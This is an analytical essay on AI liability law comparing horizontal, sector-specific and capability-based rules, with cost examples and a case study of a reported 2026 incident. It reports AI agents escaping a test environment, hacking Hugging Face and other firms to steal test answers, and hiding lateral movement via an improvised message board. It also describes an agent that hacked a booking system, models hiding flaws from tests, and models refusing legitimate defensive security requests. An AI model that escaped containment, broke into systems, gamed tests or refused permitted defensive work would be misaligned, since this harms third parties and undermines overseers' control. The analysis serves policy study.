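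Weil thinks fears for innovation are overstated because, if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still have strong reasons to build it after paying for the harm it does. He adds that strict liability has no compliance rules to vary from state to state. A company has the same incentive everywhere to make its product safe enough to justify the liability risk. This is a reasonable answer for start-ups that fear audits and paperwork more than accidents, but it is less reassuring for a start-up that would have to buy insurance that insurers don't want to sell.

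Legislators could exempt small firms, but they would need to define "small" carefully. Character.AI had about 70 employees in 2025, and the attorneys general say more than 20 million people used it each month. An exemption based on headcount would have covered it. One based on training costs might cover any firm that adapts somebody else's model, however many users it has.

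## Which design better rewards alignment work and testing before release?

Most alignment work improves a model in every use, while testing more often improves it in only one. If a developer trains its model to stop and ask when information is missing, the model should do so in a hospital, a delivery van and an accountant's office. The developer might also test the model on thousands of incomplete scans and then add a warning for doctors, but that warning would not protect cyclists from the van. A liability rule can give a developer good reason to pay for one kind of work and little reason to pay for the other.

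### One general repair or several local ones

Suppose a model causes $30 million of expected harm a year in each of four sectors: medicine, transport, finance and office work. Alignment work costing $25 million a year would cut the harm in every sector by 30%, or $36 million in total. The developer could instead buy separate fixes, each of which costs $5 million a year and cuts the harm in one sector by a fifth, or $6 million.

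Alignment work is better for society because it produces a net gain of $11 million, compared with $4 million for four fixes. After the alignment work, a fix would save $4.2 million, so it would no longer be worth buying.

If only two sectors charge the developer for accidents, alignment saves it $18 million, less than the $25 million alignment costs, so it will buy a separate fix for each of those sectors instead. It will still choose fixes if a third sector charges it too. Alignment would then save it $27 million, for a net gain of $2 million, but three fixes would give it a net gain of $3 million.

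The table shows what the developer buys under different rules, in millions of dollars a year.

| Liability rule | Developer's saving from alignment | Developer's saving from each fix | What it buys | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One horizontal rule, developer pays in full | 36 | 6 | Alignment | 84 |
| Four sector rules, developer pays in full | 36 | 6 | Alignment | 84 |
| Three sector rules, developer pays in full | 27 | 6 | Three fixes | 102 |
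| Two sector rules, developer pays in full | 18 | 6 | Two fixes | 108 |
| One horizontal rule, developer pays half | 18 | 3 | Nothing | 120 |

How well a liability design rewards alignment work and testing before release depends on how much of the harm the rules cover and whether the developer pays for it. Four sector rules that together cover all the harm have the same effect as one horizontal rule. A horizontal rule that leaves half the cost with deployers rewards this work less than two sector rules that charge the developer in full.

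Sector rules are seldom complete. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. No legislature is likely to write a liability rule for gym bookings, and few people would sue over a lost place in a class. But a model that breaks into one system to finish a task may break into others, and alignment work could correct this behavior wherever the model is used.

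The table assumes that customers pay nothing extra for a safer model. If they pay more, the developer recovers some of the value of alignment even where it owes no damages. Tsoy's model of a developer and its customers suggests that the amount recovered will often be too little. In the model, *n* examples of general safety training are as effective as *n*^ρ examples from a customer's own data, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is ½, 10,000 general examples are as effective as 100 specialised ones. But the general examples help every customer at once, so general training can be well worth buying.

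Let φ be the share of the gains that the developer wins when it negotiates fees. If customers pay by subscription and still add some training themselves, the developer does only a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the general training that would maximize the industry's total profit, or a quarter when φ and ρ are both ½.

The developer does even less safety work if customers pay for each use, because the fee makes a customer less competitive, and the customer loses more than the developer gains. This complicates Shavell's argument for charging by use. Usage fees can discourage risky overuse, but they may also give the developer less reason to make each use safe.

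### When is a test worth paying for?

A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result, so liability affects spending on tests more than it affects spending on repairs.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm after release. A $1 million test would find the flaw 80% of the time if it existed, and a repair would cost $10 million. The test therefore has an 8% chance of leading to a repair that saves a net $40 million, which gives the test an expected value of $3.2 million before its own cost. A developer that must pay for all the harm will buy it.

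A developer that must pay for 30% of the harm would owe $15 million if it released the flawed model, so it would spend $10 million to repair a flaw it knew about. But an 8% chance of saving $5 million is worth only $400,000, so it wouldn't spend $1 million on the test. Repairing a known flaw is worthwhile if the developer bears more than 20% of the harm, but the test is worthwhile only if it bears more than 45%. A developer whose share is between those figures would repair a known flaw but has no financial reason to test for unknown ones.

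Models that can recognise tests weaken the incentive further. If the model hides the flaw and the test therefore finds it only 20% of the time, the test is worth $800,000, and even a fully liable developer will not buy it. The developer would still have reason to fund research into better tests, since one that found the flaw 80% of the time would be worth $3.2 million.

### Precautions a court can see

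Strict liability rewards any work that reduces harm, while negligence rewards only work a court can check. According to Weil, strict liability would encourage work such as changes to a system's basic design, interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing before release or even before wide internal use.

In the four-sector example, courts might be able to check whether the developer had bought each fix but not to judge its alignment research. Under negligence, the developer would then spend $20 million on four fixes and owe nothing, leaving victims to bear $96 million of harm. Alignment would have cost $5 million more and left $84 million of harm.

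Sector-specific negligence standards can also weaken the incentive to do alignment work, even when they cover every industry. To decide whether alignment was a reasonable precaution, a court has to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. In a hospital case, a court that considered only medical accidents would find that a $25 million precaution prevented $9 million of harm, and would not find the developer negligent for omitting it. Courts in the other three sectors would reach the same conclusion. A court applying a general standard could count all $36 million of harm across the four sectors, if the patient's lawyers presented evidence of it.

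American plaintiffs will probably have to rely mostly on negligence for now. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to encourage stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The comparison is reasonable for testing, because an expert witness can say which standard checks a company skipped, but weaker for alignment, where experts still disagree about which methods work.

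Courts can narrow the gap between negligence and strict liability by inferring carelessness from the accident itself. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court could reasonably find fault without examining the car's software. Developers would then have a reason to prevent obvious failures by any method that worked, including alignment. Carelessness is harder to infer when an AI gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

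### When test results become evidence

Tests leave records that a claimant can use. The best-known cautionary example is Ford's analysis of the costs and benefits of an $11 safety change to its Pinto car. Ford decided not to make the change, and the analysis caused a huge controversy when it became public, as MacCoun recalls in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider cases about car accidents. They awarded punitive damages more often when the carmaker had systematically compared risks with costs. In a later experiment in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for making this comparison, although the size of the awards depended on how lawyers presented the comparison. Negligence law, however, expects companies to weigh costs against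 risks.

Punitive damages for known flaws can make testing a bad investment. Suppose a test reveals a flaw that would cause $8 million of harm and cost $10 million to repair. On the usual economic view, the developer should leave the flaw and pay for the harm. But if a jury would add $20 million because the developer knew about the flaw, the developer will repair it. It then spends $2 million more than if it had not tested, plus the cost of the test.

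These experiments concern companies that found a danger and chose not to remove it. A developer that finds a danger and removes it is in a much better position, and its records may help it. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, advise companies to document the risks, the containment measures and who gave approval before relaxing a model's safeguards. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness.

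Test records matter most when liability depends on what the developer knew. Under strict liability, the developer owes compensation whether or not it tested the system, so a bad test result adds little to its liability unless the court can also award punitive damages. Negligence law covers risks that a developer should have known about, so the developer gains less by not testing. But if the developer skipped a test, the claimant has to prove that a careful developer would have run it.

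### Disclosure, compliance defences and approval

A duty to publish test results can reduce the number of tests. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) compares companies that must disclose what they learn with companies that may withhold it. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of the information that companies already have. But companies investigate more when they can withhold bad news, which could make voluntary disclosure better overall. The same is true under a negligence rule.

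Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules work equally well. Customers know the company will compensate them, so they have no reason to pay less for a riskier product, and the company gains nothing by hiding the risk. Strict liability therefore removes a conflict between testing and openness that remains under negligence.

An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. Shavell concluded that sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that society does better if they must disclose it. All this work is about sellers and buyers, but publishing AI test results also helps regulators, other developers and people who will never buy the model, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

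Legislators can avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to run particular tests as well as disclose the results, so that developers cannot protect themselves by skipping the tests. This works only for dangers that someone has already thought to test for.

Incident reporting has a similar problem, because developers can only report the incidents they find. Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion in July 2026. According to Cohen and colleagues, it found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, two of which had not noticed. If Anthropic had not looked, those two might never have had anyone to sue. A duty to report incidents should therefore come with a duty to keep and check test records.

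In the four-sector example, a compliance defence for developers that bought all four fixes would leave $96 million of harm, just as negligence did. A narrower protection would keep test results out of court but still make the developer pay for harm. Under negligence, claimants would lose some of their best evidence, but they would lose much less under strict liability because they would not have to show what the developer knew.

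Approval before release makes testing a condition of selling the model, whatever the developer expects to pay in damages. Weil objects that companies have only limited reason to keep investing in safety once they have approval, which is an argument for keeping liability as well. Approval before sale may also come too late to prevent harm from models that companies use internally. Most AI regulation does not cover such use, according to Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

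### Tests that sector regulators can require

Sector regulators can examine one use closely. They can also require a test that liability would not make worthwhile for the developer, such as the $1 million test when the developer bears only 30% of the harm.

Sector-specific requirements can affect an AI developer even if they apply only to its customers. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for firms that sell AI products never reduces the developer's investment in safety and can increase it. Firms that must meet the standard will pay more for an AI model that brings them closer to it. But if the standard is too strict, they may stop using the AI model.

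The main weakness of sector tests is that they examine individual products and may miss a shared cause. A medical regulator might find that a diagnostic tool ignores missing images, while a transport authority finds that a van ignores a dead camera. Each could order a fix to its own product without learning that both contain the same model. The regulators could share their results, or a single authority could set requirements for the model's developer.

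Tsoy finds that requiring the developer to do a moderate minimum of safety training would increase the industry's total profit if customers were still adding training of their own. The requirement would make the developer do general safety work that its customers want but none wants to fund alone. The model assumes perfect enforcement and measures safety work by the amount of training data. A real regulator would find alignment much harder to measure.

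### The Hugging Face intrusion

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. It had cut the test environment off from the internet except for one controlled link. Cohen and colleagues report that the models escaped on 9 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems two days later, and carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. According to Kahn and Forlini, the models were trying to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models, including one it had not yet released, were responsible (Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026).

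A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. On-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into other companies' services, including a Modal Labs customer's account.

Better alignment might have kept the model from breaking into another company to cheat on a test, and so might a better-sealed environment. Sridhar Iyer, of the security company Versa, told Kahn and Forlini that security controls must remain outside the model and work regardless of its instructions. Courts can inspect such controls fairly easily, so negligence claims would push developers towards stronger containment but give them less reason to find out why their models tried to escape.

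### Which laws cover a test that goes wrong?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the incident in a California court on 29 September. LASST says that responding to the intrusion diverted its work and resources, Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

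LASST relies partly on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. California's AB 316 bars OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge. It argues that OpenAI's staff knew about the access or deliberately avoided knowing, since they turned off safeguards and gave the agents tasks the agents could not solve as intended. The suit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warning of 27 June may help LASST, although knowing that agents are misbehaving inside a network is different from knowing that they will attack another company.

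A company without a monitoring tool would not have received this warning. If courts treat such warnings as proof of knowledge but don't fault companies for failing to monitor, developers will have a reason to monitor less.

The federal hacking law may also apply. Cohen and colleagues point out that one of its provisions covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, and that victims can bring civil claims. They argue that turning off safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks could be reckless. This is plausible, but the access must still be intentional. They cite cases against Porsche over a software update and against the creator of a self-replicating program, but both defendants meant to send out their software, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained.

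Negligence fits the facts better because a court could ask whether staff should have stopped the evaluation in June, but purely financial losses remain an obstacle. Technology companies are also likely to argue that they took reasonable measures, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Experts it consulted said that plaintiffs might also sue the breached company. If Hugging Face had to pay its users, it could try to recover the money from OpenAI, so the developer might bear some of the cost.

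Hugging Face may not want to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In Shavell's terms, good relations between companies lower the chance of a claim. LASST's suit partly makes up for this, but it seeks a court order against future intrusions, not compensation for the harm. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would make the whole industry change how it develops models. That could work, though a judge would be doing something close to a regulator's job.

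Sector-specific liability rules would probably not have covered the intrusion, because OpenAI was not using the models in medicine, transport or any other regulated sector. A capability-based rule suits the case much better, since OpenAI was measuring the ability that made the models dangerous. Such a rule would need to apply as soon as a developer starts running the model, because one that began at release would miss the intrusion.

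### Would the Product Liability Directive apply?

The European Union's Product Liability Directive comes too late for the July intrusion, but a similar accident in 2027 would raise two questions.

A developer has a defence if it had neither put its model on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that is not already on the market, and a company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A claimant could therefore argue that a developer testing a model in a Dublin data centre had put it into service, though a court might find that a test is not yet commercial use. If the test took place in Texas, the claimant's argument would fail even if the victim lived in Paris, because the first use was not in the EU.

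A model already on sale would be easier to cover. One of the models in the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, became widely available on 9 July, the day the models escaped. A developer in that position could not say that it had never marketed the model, but it could still argue that the version with its safeguards off was a different product that no customer could buy.

Whether anyone could claim also depends on who was hurt. Hugging Face could not, because it is a company. Someone who kept a private project on its servers might claim if the agents destroyed the files, but not if they only copied them. If agents disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family could have a claim. The Directive would therefore cover some of the worst consequences of an escape but few of the losses in an ordinary one.

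The gap affects how carefully a developer tests. For example, the $1 million test might also have a 1% chance of an escape that would cause $100 million of harm. Containment costing $300,000 would cut that chance to 0.1%, reducing the expected harm from $1 million to $100,000. A developer that must pay for harm after release, but not for accidents during testing, will run the test without the containment.

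A law that covers test accidents also should not be much stricter than the law that applies after release. The mismatch could lead a developer to cancel a worthwhile test. If the developer must pay for every accident during testing but only half the harm after release, the test is worth $200,000 to it before counting the risk of an escape. Containment and the remaining risk of escape would cost it $400,000, so it will cancel the test. If it must pay for all harm at both stages, it will run the test with containment and gain a net $1.8 million.

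### The three designs on the five tests

The table compares typical versions of the three designs. A particular law could do better or worse.

| Test | Horizontal | Sector specific | Capability-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Most uses, including new ones, but a law may exclude financial loss, companies or unreleased models | Familiar accidents in listed industries, but not uses between sectors or most accidents during testing | Harm from powerful models in any industry, and during testing if the law says so, but not harm from weaker models |
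| How much of the cost reaches the developer? | All of it if victims can sue the developer for the full amount, less if courts divide the fault | Often little, because a hospital or insurer pays first and may not recover the money | Usually most of it, because the rule names the developer |
| Can courts see the precautions that matter? | They need not under strict liability, but under negligence they must judge many unfamiliar uses | Yes for tests of one use, because experts know what to check, but rarely for alignment | They need not under strict liability, but someone must measure the capability |
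| Can the defendant pay? | Large developers can pay for ordinary accidents, but small ones often cannot | Often, because many sectors already have compulsory insurance or a fund | Only up to a point, because the worst harms exceed any developer's assets |
| What does it cost useful products? | Little for harmless uses, which produce few claims, but insurers struggle to price unpredictable ones | Lawmakers can adjust the rule to each use, but firms face several sets of rules | Little for most small firms, but developers may withhold powerful models or restrict what they can do |

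Strict horizontal liability gives developers the best reason to pay for alignment across ordinary uses, if they can pay damages. Strict liability based on a model's capabilities gives them the same reason to align powerful models, and can more easily cover accidents before release. Sector regulators are better at specifying tests for particular uses, and a legislature can combine their requirements with either kind of liability.

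The advantage of sector rules is clearest in compensating people for harm. Lawmakers who also want to encourage alignment work should give a sector's insurers or fund the right to recover payouts from the developer, and should bar contracts from waiving that right.

The damage to useful products is hardest to judge for rules about hacking. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company turned to an open Chinese model for help because leading American models kept refusing its requests. Delangue told Kahn and Forlini that analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. A developer that must pay whenever its model helps a hacker has a reason to refuse even more of these requests, and it would not have to pay for attacks that defenders then failed to stop.
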